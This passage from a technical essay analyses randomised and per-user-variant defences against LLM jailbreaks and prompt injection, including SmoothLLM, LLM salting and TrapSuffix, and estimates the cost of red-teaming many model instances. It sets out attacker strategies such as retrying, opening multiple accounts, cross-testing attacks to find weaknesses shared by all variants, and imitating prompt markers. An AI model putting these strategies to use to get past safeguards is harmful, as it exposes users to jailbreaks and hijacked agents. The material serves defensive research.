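To avoid this loss, Robey and colleagues tried returning the response to the original prompt unless every altered copy produced a harmful response. They report that normal performance recovered and robustness stayed about the same. As described, though, this rule would return the harmful response whenever a suffix worked on the original prompt but failed on at least one altered copy, so the description probably leaves out a step.

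They also calculate how likely SmoothLLM is to stop a suffix, assuming the suffix always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. Real attacks may not have such a sharp cut-off, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic version of the guarantee. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues change the defence to vote over reworded copies of the prompt, because altering characters gives less protection against attacks that work through their meaning.

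### The effect of retries

Suppose an attack succeeds on a fraction $p$ of configurations, and the system draws a new configuration for each request. As with repeated sampling from one model, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For $p=0.2$ and $k=10$, this is 89%. Here, though, the randomness comes from the defence itself. If the operator had drawn one configuration and kept it, repeating the attack would not help, and the chance of success would stay at 20%, assuming the attack either always or never works on a given configuration.

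Voting changes the calculation. With ten copies, the attack has to succeed on at least six, which happens with probability

$$\sum_{i=6}^{10}\binom{10}{i}p^i(1-p)^{10-i}$$

For $p=0.2$, this is only 0.6% per request if the copies are independent and the judge makes no mistakes. The chances of at least one success are then:

| Tries | One configuration, kept | New configuration each time | Vote over ten copies each time |
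|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 20% | 49% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 20% | 89% | 6.2% |
| 50 | 20% | over 99.9% | 27% |

An attacker would need about 350 tries against the vote to get the 89% chance of success that ten tries give when one randomly chosen copy answers each request. But voting helps only against attacks that fail on most copies. If an attack works on 70% of copies, the vote raises its chance of success on one request from 70% to 85%.

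Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, showed how retries affect a defence for image classifiers that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote on what the image shows. They compared a version that drew new noise for every prediction with one that reused the same noise. The more times an attacker resubmitted the same image, the less likely the version with new noise was to classify it correctly every time, even with votes over 100 copies. The version with fixed noise gave the same answer each time.

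Lucas and colleagues also checked whether fixing the noise made it easier to design an attack against three defences. It made little or no difference for two of them. The third, which uses an image-generating model to clean the noise away, classified 67% of attacked images correctly with fixed noise and 88% with random noise, but alternating between three noise patterns also gave 88%. They conclude that the protection comes from averaging or cleaning the image, not from unpredictability. If a chatbot's random choices were fixed, a misuser would gain nothing by sending the same prompt again but could still reword it.

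### When a fresh draw still helps

Randomisation can help against an attacker who has few tries. Suppose there are five configurations, each vulnerable to a different attack. If every user has the same known configuration, an attacker can choose the matching attack and succeed against all of them. If the system instead picks a configuration at random for each request, any one of these attacks works on about a fifth of requests. This benefit depends on attacks transferring poorly between configurations, and it disappears if one attack works on all five.

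A misuser who can retry is a different matter, unless the operator detects the failed attempts. Suppose that after each failure the operator blocks the attacker with probability $d$. The attacker then succeeds before being blocked with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+d-pd}$$

With $p=0.2$, this is 33% if the operator catches half of the failures and 71% if it catches a tenth. Detection is harder here than on a web server, where each wrong guess at a memory layout caused a crash. Ordinary users also receive refusals, so blocking an account after each refusal would shut them out. A misuser may also be able to open more accounts.

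Drawing a new configuration for each request also helps if an attack has to succeed several times in a row. If an attack has five steps and each works on 20% of configurations, it gets through all five with probability $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%, so it needs 3,125 attempts at the whole sequence on average. An attacker who can save their progress and retry only the failed step needs an average of 25 tries at single steps. In a conversation, an attacker could do this by resending the part that has already worked, so an operator who lets users edit the history would lose much of the benefit.

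### Attacks that work on average

Instead of repeating an attack that works on a few configurations, an attacker can look for one that works on most of them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applies this idea to image classifiers under the name "expectation over transformation". Some defences randomly resize or crop an image before classifying it, so that small changes designed to fool the classifier no longer line up. An attacker who knows what kinds of transformation the defence uses can test each candidate image on many random draws and improve its average result,

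$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,[f(t(x))]$$

where $x$ is the image, $t$ a transformation drawn from the defence's distribution $T$, and $f$ a score for how well the attack works. The attacker doesn't need to know which transformation the defence will draw next.

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that attacks adapted to three randomised defences defeated all three. Another defence combined many random transformations, and its designers claimed that under attack it was 24 times as accurate as a model trained on attacked images. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) retested it with a stronger attack and found that earlier tests had overestimated its robustness. A broader review, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), concludes that adding randomness rarely helps unless there is a principled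 reason for it.

Randomness can also make a defence look weaker than it is. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that a randomised classifier may misclassify an image once by chance even if it is right on average, and argues that testers should count an attack as successful only if it fools the classifier's average prediction over many draws. That rule makes sense for a classifier that averages predictions before answering, but not for a chatbot that returns a single draw to an attacker who can retry.

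The image results do not prove that random defences fail for language models, because searching for text is harder than making small changes to an image. Robey and colleagues could not run the suffix attack's search on SmoothLLM directly, so they adapted the attack by searching on an approximation of the defence and transferring the suffixes. These worked no better than ordinary suffixes, but that may be only because the approximation was poor.

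Later evidence is less favourable. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compares three attacks on SmoothLLM, with three ways of altering the characters:

| Attack | No defence | Replace scattered characters | Insert characters | Replace a block of characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 76% | 48% | 62% | 52% |
| AutoDAN | 90% | 56% | 78% | 74% |
| The new attack | 92% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

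The paper's explanation is that the older attacks depend on exact wording, which SmoothLLM can disrupt, while the new attack depends on meaning, which survives a few wrong characters. Altered prompts may also look unlike the examples in a model's safety training, which could explain why the new attack did slightly better with the defence than without it.

Other kinds of defence have also failed against attacks adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

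### How the designs meet the conditions for moving-target defence

All three designs change the target as often as possible and keep the next configuration unpredictable. This helps little if the attacker can retry or if one attack works on most configurations. It matters more whether the variation affects something the attack depends on.

SmoothLLM meets this condition for suffixes, which depend on their exact characters, but much less well for attacks written in ordinary language. The eight-model system varies more because its models come from several developers, but half of them are versions of Llama 2, and many attacks transfer even between unrelated models. FlexLLM has thousands of possible settings, but the small difference between random and fixed settings suggests that many of them are vulnerable to the same attacks. FlexLLM is the only one of the three that doesn't multiply the computation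 needed for each response.

The gains reported for the eight-model system and FlexLLM were measured only against attacks that existed before the defence. Chen and colleagues describe an adaptive test of FlexLLM in which two attacks never succeeded on Llama 2, but neither attack had succeeded on that model without the defence, so the test doesn't show whether FlexLLM helps. They also tested attacks that use whichever decoding settings suit them best, and report that these did no better against FlexLLM than the ordinary versions. Any operator who chooses the settings prevents attackers from choosing them, even without changing them at random.

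Of the attacks tested against SmoothLLM, only the adapted suffix attack was designed to target the defence. Two of the others appeared in 2024, after the first version of SmoothLLM, but they targeted models without it. The preprint claimed the state of the art, whereas the journal version (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2025) claims "improved robustness".

Applications often put markers around a user's text to separate it from the operator's instructions. A user who knows the markers can imitate them to make their own text look like instructions. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) proposes a newer defence that varies the structure of the prompt so that attackers cannot work it out by experimenting. Its original design picks the markers at random from a fixed pool, so a marker that leaks in one response may be valid again later.

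In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) generate new markers for every request instead of choosing them from a fixed pool. They tested 16 attacks on Llama 3.3 70B. One attack made the model reveal its markers 47% of the time with the fixed pool and never with new markers. Another attack's success rate fell from 88% to 38%. This helps if the attacker has only one try, but if each try has an independent 38% chance of success, the attack is 99% likely to work at least once in ten tries.

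## Giving each user or customer a different variant

If a provider draws a new configuration for every request, a persistent attacker gets a new chance with every retry. The provider can avoid this by giving each user or customer one fixed variant. Repeating a failed attack then achieves nothing, and an attack developed on one account may fail on another. Websites have long used a similar principle to protect stored passwords, and cryptographers have worked out which attacks it stops.

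### Password salts

A well-run website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the hashes has to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match.

Sites that use the same hash function give the same password the same hash, so the thief can do most of this work in advance. If there are $N$ possible passwords, a table of all their hashes reduces the later attack to a single lookup. *Fixing Cracks in the Concrete* (Dodis, Guo and Katz) describes a method by Hellman that uses a smaller table, with about $N^{2/3}$ entries, and takes about $N^{2/3}$ steps. For a trillion passwords, that is about 100 million entries and 100 million steps, instead of up to a trillion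 guesses. Rainbow tables are a later improvement. According to *T/Key* (Kogan, Manohar and Boneh, 2017), their inventor showed how to break Windows password hashes with them.

A salt is a random value that the site chooses for each account and combines with the password before hashing. The site stores it next to the hash and doesn't need to keep it secret. The salt in effect gives each account its own hash function, so a table of hashes computed for one account is useless for another.

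Dodis and colleagues calculated how much salts help. In their model, an attacker prepares $S$ bits of information about the hash function in advance, then sees a salt and a hash, and can evaluate the function $T$ more times. With $K$ possible salts and $N$ equally likely passwords, the attacker's chance of success is at most on the order of

$$\frac{ST}{KN}+\frac{T\log N}{N}$$

The first term is what the preparation contributes, and the second is roughly the attacker's chance of success by guessing alone. Suppose there are a trillion passwords, and $S$ and $T$ are both 100 million. Without salts, $K=1$ and the first term is 10,000. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the formula sets no limit, and Hellman's method would probably succeed. With a trillion possible salts, the first term falls to one in 100 million, so the preparation adds almost nothing to the second term. Ignoring the logarithm,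 the second term is one in 10,000, which is the chance of finding the password in 100 million guesses.

Kogan and colleagues restate the result as a minimum amount of work. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an attacker who succeeds with probability $\epsilon$ needs

$$T\left(1+\frac{S}{K}\right)\ge \epsilon N$$

If there are as many salts as bits of information the attacker has prepared ($K=S$), preparation can at most halve the attacker's work. The number of salts therefore has to be large compared with the number of bits the attacker can prepare.

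Salts also stop an attacker from using one guess against many accounts. Farshim and Tessaro point out in *Password Hashing and Preprocessing* that without salts, every guess could match any user's password, so about $N$ guesses are enough to recover everyone's. With salts, recovering 1,000 passwords takes roughly 1,000 times as much work as recovering one.

Salts do not make it harder to guess the password of one particular account, and they don't protect people who choose common passwords. Tupsamudre and Lodha (2020), in *Passwords*, report that about 1% of some 32 million RockYou users had the password "123456". The most popular password among 70 million Yahoo users also accounted for about 1%. An attacker who tries one such password on every account will get into about 1% of them, whether or not the site uses salts.

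A jailbreak that exploits a weakness shared by all variants is like a common password. The comparison with passwords also breaks down because two variants fine-tuned from the same base model share most of their behaviour, whereas hash functions with different salts behave as if they were unrelated.

### Salting a language model

The security company Sophos applied the idea to language models in 2025. In *Locking it down*, Vörös compares ready-made jailbreaks to rainbow tables because an attacker can prepare a jailbreak once and use it against every chatbot built on the same model.

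Sophos's method, "LLM salting", changes the refusal direction described earlier. The researchers fine-tuned each model to predict example answers, as usual, which keeps the model helpful and preserves its refusals. They also penalised the model whenever its activations on a harmful prompt pointed along the old refusal direction, so it had to keep refusing but represent refusal differently. They applied this penalty only in layers 16 to 20, where activations during refusals were most closely aligned with the old direction.

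The tests used Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, with 300 suffix jailbreaks for each that had all worked on the original model. After ordinary fine-tuning or a change of system prompt, about 40% to 60% still worked on Llama 2. After salting, 2.75% (about eight) worked on Llama 2 and 1.35% (about four) on Vicuna. Salting did not noticeably change scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Comparison with ordinary fine-tuning shows that salting did more than disturb the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning kept the activations closely aligned with the old refusal direction, which may be why so many of the jailbreaks still worked.

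The experiment covers two small models from 2023 and one kind of attack, adversarial suffixes. These depend on exact details of the model they were made for, so they are probably among the easiest jailbreaks to stop by varying the model. Vörös leaves larger models and other attacks to future work.

He also does not report any attacks developed on a salted model. An attacker with an account on a salted model could search it for new jailbreaks, just as a thief can still guess the password of a single salted account. The experiment shows that salting makes old suffixes useless, but it does not show whether new ones are harder to find.

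It also doesn't show that two customers with salted models would be vulnerable to different attacks. The penalty moves a model away from the old refusal direction, but it contains no random value that differs between customers, so two models trained this way might end up with similar refusal directions and share new weaknesses. Using different random seeds for the fine-tuning may not separate them much, since Chang and colleagues found that models post-trained from the same base model with different seeds broke on nearly the same jailbreaks. If so, the method would be like using one password salt for a whole website. Tables made for other sites would fail, but an attacker could make a new table that worked on every account.

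Vörös suggests that salting in effect reverses the refusal direction, so a suffix that used to push the model away from refusal now pushes it towards refusal. If so, all salted copies might be vulnerable to suffixes that push the opposite way. A provider could instead choose a random new direction for each customer. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so there are plenty of possible directions. But someone would still have to test whether models with different refusal directions have different weaknesses.

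### Different copies of an image classifier

Researchers have directly tested whether attacks on image classifiers transfer between copies. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) consider a company that sells a classifier to many customers, for example in self-driving cars. A malicious buyer alters a road sign until their own car misreads it, then waits for other cars to drive past. Finding a suitable alteration might take 10,000 tries, which the attacker can make on their own car but not on a stranger's. If every car has the same classifier, they will all misread the altered sign.

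The simplest way to make the copies differ is to train each one separately with different randomness. In a test on traffic signs, this reduced one attack's success rate on another copy to 6.5%. Changing the weights of a single trained classifier, which requires no further training, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

Their best method relies on how attackers search. An attacker changes an image slightly, checks whether the classifier is closer to a mistake, and continues in whichever direction helps. The method adds a component that creates many small, steep bumps and holes in the classifier's output. These lead the search to a mistake that exists only because of the added component. The bumps and holes are in different places in each copy. The classifier's ordinary weaknesses remain, but the attacker is less likely to find them.

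This protection depends on hiding the weights. Zhang and colleagues assume that buyers can only send images to their copy and see the results, either because it runs on a remote server or because special hardware protects it. Someone who could read the weights might be able to remove the added component and attack the original classifier.

*Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who does have the weights. The model's owner uses one version at a time and replaces it whenever someone steals it. The attacker keeps every stolen version and can look for images that fool all of them before attacking the new one. The owner has no new training data, which may be expensive or, in content moderation, distressing to collect.

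Ding and colleagues make the versions differ by adding unrelated synthetic images to the training data. Each class of real images gets its own kind of synthetic image, and each version gets a different set. Each version therefore learns some irrelevant features of its own, which attacks on it tend to exploit. They choose each new set to minimise transfer from all earlier versions. They report that this worked significantly better than existing methods on three image-classification tasks.

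The two studies seem to disagree about training with different randomness. Doing so made most attacks fail in the traffic-sign test, but Ding and colleagues say that models trained on the same data tend to have much the same weaknesses, even if their starting weights or the order of the data differ. The type of attacker may explain the difference. An attacker who sees only one version's answers will usually stop at the smallest change that fools it, which may not be enough to fool another version. An attacker with the weights of several versions can look for a larger change that fools them all.

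### Adapters trained as a defence

Adapters are a natural way to give each customer a different variant. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B. Jailbreak suffixes that had often worked on the original models all failed when tried on the adapted ones.

Du and colleagues conclude that adapters fundamentally change which suffixes work, but they trained their adapters specifically to interfere with suffix attacks. They chose 100 "trap" suffixes and trained each model so that a search program would tend to select them, even though these suffixes usually produced harmless answers. An ordinary adapter, such as one trained on a customer's legal documents, isn't designed to do this. When Sophos applied ordinary fine-tuning to Llama 2, about half of the old suffixes still worked. Du and colleagues also tested transfer only between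 an original model and its adapted version, not between two customers' adapters.

Unlike Sophos, Du and colleagues also ran suffix searches on the defended models. They report an average success rate of 0.01, which is 1%, although the abstract gives it as "below 0.01%". This rate excludes successful jailbreaks that contained part of a trap suffix, because an operator could recognise them. Across five attacks, three models and 100 harmful requests, 124 jailbreaks succeeded, and 109 of them were traceable in this way. Counting all 124, the success rate was about 8%, compared with 53% without the defence. That is still a large improvement, but a hijacker may not care whether someone can later recognise the attack.

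Du and colleagues suggest tracing suffixes back to their source models as future work. Tracing might be more useful if each customer's copy had different trap suffixes, because a suffix found in an attack could then show whose copy the attacker had used to develop it.

### What changes for hijackers and misusers

Suppose any given attack works on 20% of variants, its success on one variant is independent of its success on another, and it either always or never works on a particular variant. A hijacker plants a prompt injection on a web page that the AI agents of 1,000 users will read. If all the agents use the same variant, the injection works on either everyone or no one. If each user has a different variant, it works on about 200 users, usually between 175 and 225.

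An untested attack with a 20% chance of working on any given variant reaches 200 of 1,000 users on average, whether they all share one variant or each have a different one. But a hijacker can test attacks in advance. If everyone has the same variant, the hijacker can try attacks on their own account until one works, then use it on all 1,000 users. If the variants differ, an attack that works on the hijacker's account still reaches only about 200 others.

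A misuser with one account has a 20% chance that the attack works, and resending it does not improve those odds. With ten accounts on different variants, the chance that it works on at least one is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. Ten retries from a single account would give the same chance against a system that changes for every request. Per-user variants are therefore more useful where opening an account requires payment or proof of identity. They do little against a misuser willing to develop a new attack on a single account.

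The formula for retries also applies to variants. If each of $N$ independent variants has a probability $q$ of being vulnerable to an attack, at least one is vulnerable with probability $1-(1-q)^N$, and all of them are with probability $q^N$. For $q=1\%$:

| Number of variants | At least one is vulnerable | All are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | practically zero |
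| 100 | 63% | practically zero |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | practically zero |

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm. If an attacker needs only one vulnerable variant (for example, to get dangerous instructions or to steal a password that many agents can access), adding variants makes the system less safe. Variants help when the main danger is that many instances fail at once, as when thousands of hijacked agents make payments before anyone can react. If the total harm is proportional to the number of affected users, variants reduce it only by making the attacker's advance testing less useful.

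### When attackers combine what they know

Real variants are not independent. Suppose instead that 10% of attacks exploit a weakness shared by every variant, and each remaining attack has a 1/9 chance of working on each variant, independently of the others. A randomly chosen attack still works on 20% of variants on average ($0.1+0.9\times\tfrac19=0.2$). But an untested injection now has a 10% chance of working on all 1,000 users, and otherwise works on about 111.

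An attacker can find the attacks that work everywhere by testing them on several accounts, or by comparing results with other attackers. If an attack has worked on $k$ variants, the probability that it works on all of them is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times(1/9)^k}$$

The results are:

| Variants on which the attack has worked | Chance that it works on every variant | Expected share of other users reached |
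|---|---|---|
| None tested | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 90% | 91% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 98.9% |

An attacker with three accounts can make the variants nearly useless by testing each attack on all three. About one attack in ten passes all three tests, so the attacker would need to try about ten attacks on average. If the variants were independent, an attack that worked on three of them would still have only a 20% chance of working on the next.

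The example also shows why measuring transfer between pairs of variants can be misleading. At a carry-over rate of 56%, nearly half of the successful attacks would fail on another user, but an attacker with three accounts can easily avoid those. Ding and colleagues therefore measure transfer from all stolen versions together, and they include cautious attackers who use an image only if it fools every earlier version.

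In what they call a preliminary investigation, Zhang and colleagues also looked at groups of buyers who combine their copies to search for an attack. The defence weakened only gradually as the group grew, so it still worked against a reasonably large group. This suggests that an attacker's search on those classifiers seldom finds weaknesses common to all copies. Language-model variants may well be different, because many jailbreaks written in ordinary language work even on models from different developers.

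### How many different variants a provider can make

A provider can make any number of variants with different weights, but they offer protection only if their weaknesses also differ. Ding and colleagues say that few if any existing techniques can produce more than three accurate image classifiers that attacks rarely transfer between. One earlier method trained five classifiers together, and attacks still transferred between pairs of them 79% of the time.

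Suppose a provider divides its users equally among five such models. An attack developed on one model reaches the 20% of users who have that model and 79% of the rest, or 83% of all users. If attacks did not transfer at all, it would reach only 20%.

Training models to have different weaknesses also takes much more computation as the number of variants grows, because the training has to compare every pair. Ten variants make 45 pairs, and 1,000 variants make 499,500. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies that produced only two and six models in this way.

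One proposal is to use a small pool of models and assign them to customers at random. In a pool of $m$ models, an attacker with one account has a $1/m$ chance of getting the same model as a particular victim, which is 17% with six models. With ten accounts, the attacker has an 84% chance of getting the victim's model at least once. As with salts, the number of variants has to be large compared with the number the attacker can study. In a pool of 1,000 models, ten accounts would give only a 1% chance of getting the victim's model, although the attacker might not need that exact model if attacks transfer well.

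### Serving costs and fairness

Storing many adapters takes fairly little space. The adapters that Du and colleagues trained averaged 15.87 megabytes, so 1,000 of them would need about 16 gigabytes, roughly the size of one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights. Storing 1,000 complete copies of that model would take about 16,000 gigabytes.

Adapters are small because they describe a change to a large table of weights using two much narrower tables. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, an adapter of the size Du and colleagues used adds two 4,096 by 8 tables. Together they contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% of the original 16.8 million.

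The running cost is harder to estimate, because measurements of a single adapter leave out the overhead of serving many. A provider with one adapter can add it to the model's weights permanently, so the model runs as fast as before. With a different adapter for each customer, the provider has to either store a complete copy of the model for each one or keep the adapters separate and do a little extra computation for each request. It also has to load the right adapter for each customer, which makes it harder to process different customers' requests together.

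Every variant also needs training and testing. Du and colleagues used four GPUs to train their adapters, and they warn that training costs rise with the size of the model. When the provider updates the base model, it will probably have to retrain all its adapters. Zhang and colleagues avoid training by changing the weights directly, but they designed their method for image classifiers that choose among a fixed set of labels.

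Customers with different variants can also receive unequal service. The TrapSuffix adapters lowered MMLU scores by 0.7 percentage points on Llama 3 8B, 1.5 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 4.2 on Vicuna 13B. These adapters were for different base models, so the figures do not measure how much adapters for the same model would vary. But if customers' variants differed by several points, some customers would get a worse product for the same price. Variants might also refuse different harmless requests, which customers would find hard to understand or challenge.

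Security would also be unequal. In the example with 1,000 users, the injection works on about 200 of them only because of the variants they happened to receive. The provider could spread the risk more evenly by giving everyone a new variant each month. But if the injection stayed on the web page for ten months and users kept visiting, about 893 would have a vulnerable variant in at least one month. Keeping the same variants would limit the damage to the original 200, but those users would remain vulnerable the whole time.

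## What it costs to evaluate many instances

A provider that gives 1,000 customers 1,000 different variants has to find out whether those variants are safe. Some of the cost is fixed, such as writing the test prompts, but most of it grows with the number of instances:

$$C=F+U\,m\,\bigl[P\,R\,(G+J)+H\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the fixed cost, $m$ the number of instances, $P$ the number of prompts and $R$ the number of responses to each prompt. $G$ and $J$ are the prices of generating and judging one response, and $H$ is the cost per instance of human red-teaming (paying people to try to make the system fail). $U$ is the number of rounds of testing, one before release and one after each update.

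### Automated tests

Chang and colleagues collected 20 responses to each of 6,226 prompts from each of 150 small models. That is 124,520 responses per model and about 18.7 million in total.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, lists what it spent on calls to commercial services. The calls averaged about 570 tokens, including the prompt, and cost about $0.0013 each for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $0.00002 for Llama 3 8B. At those prices, 124,520 responses would cost about $157 from Haiku and $2.30 from Llama. Testing 150 instances would cost about $23,500 and $350, respectively. Jailbreak prompts are often long, so the actual cost would probably be higher.

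Judging can cost more than generating. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system in which three judges scored every response, and judging took 54% to 72% of the spending. If judging took the same share in the test on Haiku, that test would cost roughly $340 to $560 per instance. Human attackers can reduce the cost of judging by reading the responses themselves. In the prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants asked for an automated verdict on only about a quarter of their attempts.

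A fixed set of prompts will miss weaknesses peculiar to one instance, and searching for those weaknesses is more expensive. *AutoRISE* spent $115.85 on two searches that took about 15 hours in total, whereas trying the resulting attacks on another model cost only $1 to $3. *AgenticRed* (2026) reports that one run of its search costs $500 to $1,000 and takes five days on three GPUs. The low cost of replaying attacks helps only if instances share weaknesses, because otherwise each instance needs its own search.

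Agents cost even more to evaluate because each test is a whole task with many steps. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) runs every request four times with up to 30 turns of dialogue, so one request can take up to 120 turns. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that a public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 a run. That is well over a thousand times the price of one of the Haiku calls above. Repeating every run eight times to measure reliability would raise the total to about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. These benchmarks measure ability, not safety, but a safety test with equally long tasks would need similar computation.

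### Human red-teaming

The seven experts who attacked agents for Zhang and colleagues worked 144 hours in total and cost about $20,000, or $139 an hour. They tested four models, at about $5,000 each, but only on banking tasks. A provider whose agents also read email and write code would need a larger test.

Public competitions get far more attempts per dollar. The 2025 contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had a prize pool of $171,800, or about 10 cents for each of its 1.8 million attempts and $7,800 for each of its 22 models. Nasr and colleagues ran a smaller contest with ten models, in which the top seven competitors shared $14,600 and the shortest successful prompt on each challenge won $200. These figures exclude the cost of running the models and the platform, and many participants earn little or nothing for their time. A provider is unlikely to attract hundreds of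 competitors for each customer's variant.

Jailbreaking also takes experts longer now that safeguards have improved. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time his red team at the UK's AI Security Institute needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which may be the same comparison. In May 2026, The Star reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

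At 10 minutes each, one expert could break 299 separate instances in about 50 hours. At 7 hours each, it would take 2,093 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work, and cost about $290,000 at the hourly rate above. These figures measure the time to a first successful jailbreak. An expert who finds none has no natural point at which to stop, so testing an instance that holds up can take much more time and money than breaking one.

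Outside testers also have deadlines. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that the time allowed ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days. The AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks and often share one connection with a cap on usage. A team that had a week and tested 299 instances one after another, day and night, could spend 34 minutes on each.

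### Testing a random sample

A provider with many thousands of instances can test a random sample of them. Suppose a share $q$ of all instances would fail the test. The chance that $m$ randomly chosen instances all pass is $(1-q)^m$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^m=0.05,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q\approx\frac{3}{m}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If more than 1% of instances would fail, a sample of 299 would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same rule to calculate how many prompts a safety benchmark needs, and it applies equally to instances.

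The table shows the sample size needed for several bounds, with two illustrative prices. The lower is the price of a cheap automated search, and the higher is what Zhang and colleagues paid for their whole exercise.

| Upper bound on the failing share | Instances to test, with no failures | Cost at $500 each | Cost at $20,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $14,500 | $580,000 |
| 5% | 59 | $29,500 | $1.2 million |
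| 1% | 299 | $150,000 | $6.0 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $1.5 million | $59.9 million |

The $6 million is an illustration, not an estimate of what any provider would pay. At $5,000 per model, the total would be about $1.5 million. For comparison, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* suggests that evaluating new models' capabilities thoroughly and on time may cost on the order of millions of dollars a year.

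The calculation assumes that the test detects every vulnerable instance. If it detects only half of them, 299 clean results put the bound at about 2%, and reaching a bound of 1% requires testing 598 instances, which costs $12 million. Evaluators can measure how much a test misses by running it on a reference model they know to be vulnerable. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

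It also assumes that no instance fails, which depends on how the tester defines failure. Davies reports that his team jailbroke every system it tested. If one jailbreak counts as a failure, a competent team may find one in all 299 instances, and the results won't show how the instances differ. The tester therefore needs a narrower definition, such as an attack that works on most requests in a dangerous field and that an expert can find within 20 hours. Even then, a single failure raises the sample needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 473.

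### More prompts cannot replace more instances

Running more prompts takes little work, but testing more instances by hand takes a lot, so a provider might prefer to test one instance very thoroughly. This measures that instance well but gives little information about how much the others differ from it.

Suppose the true failure rates of the instances have a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$ (for "between"), and single results from one instance have a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$ (for "within"). A tester who picks $m$ instances at random and runs $n$ independent tests on each gets an average with variance

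$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}$$

More tests per instance reduce only the second term. Suppose a fleet has an average failure rate of 20%, a $\sigma_b$ of 5 percentage points and a $\sigma_w$ of 40 points. That $\sigma_w$ is about right for results that are either a success or a failure. A tester with a budget of 10,000 responses could divide them among instances in several ways. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average.

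| Instances | Responses from each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 100 | 0.6 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.4 points |

A million responses from a single instance would still leave an error of 5.0 points.

Chang and colleagues compared data recipes (different selections of pretraining text) by how often the resulting models answered jailbreak prompts. Each model gave about 64,000 responses, so random variation in the responses could account for an error of at most 0.2 points. But models trained on the same recipe differed from each other, so an estimate of a recipe's average from a single model had a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three models from separate pretraining runs reduced the standard error to 1.99 points, which is 3.44 divided by the square root of three, as the formula predicts.

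The prompts may not be independent either. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, a benchmark contains only 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. A set of 520 prompts would then be equivalent to about 153 independent ones.

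Comparing two variants takes more tests than putting an upper bound on one variant's failure rate. According to Kaur, 299 tests without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that a model fails at most 1% of the time. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%.

### The effective number of instances

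Kaur's correction for similar prompts also works for similar instances. If the results of any two instances have a correlation of $\rho$ because of something they share, such as a base model, then $m$ of them are worth

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent instances. With a correlation of zero, 299 instances are worth 299. With a correlation of 0.2, they are worth about 4.9, and no number of them can be worth more than $1/\rho=5$.

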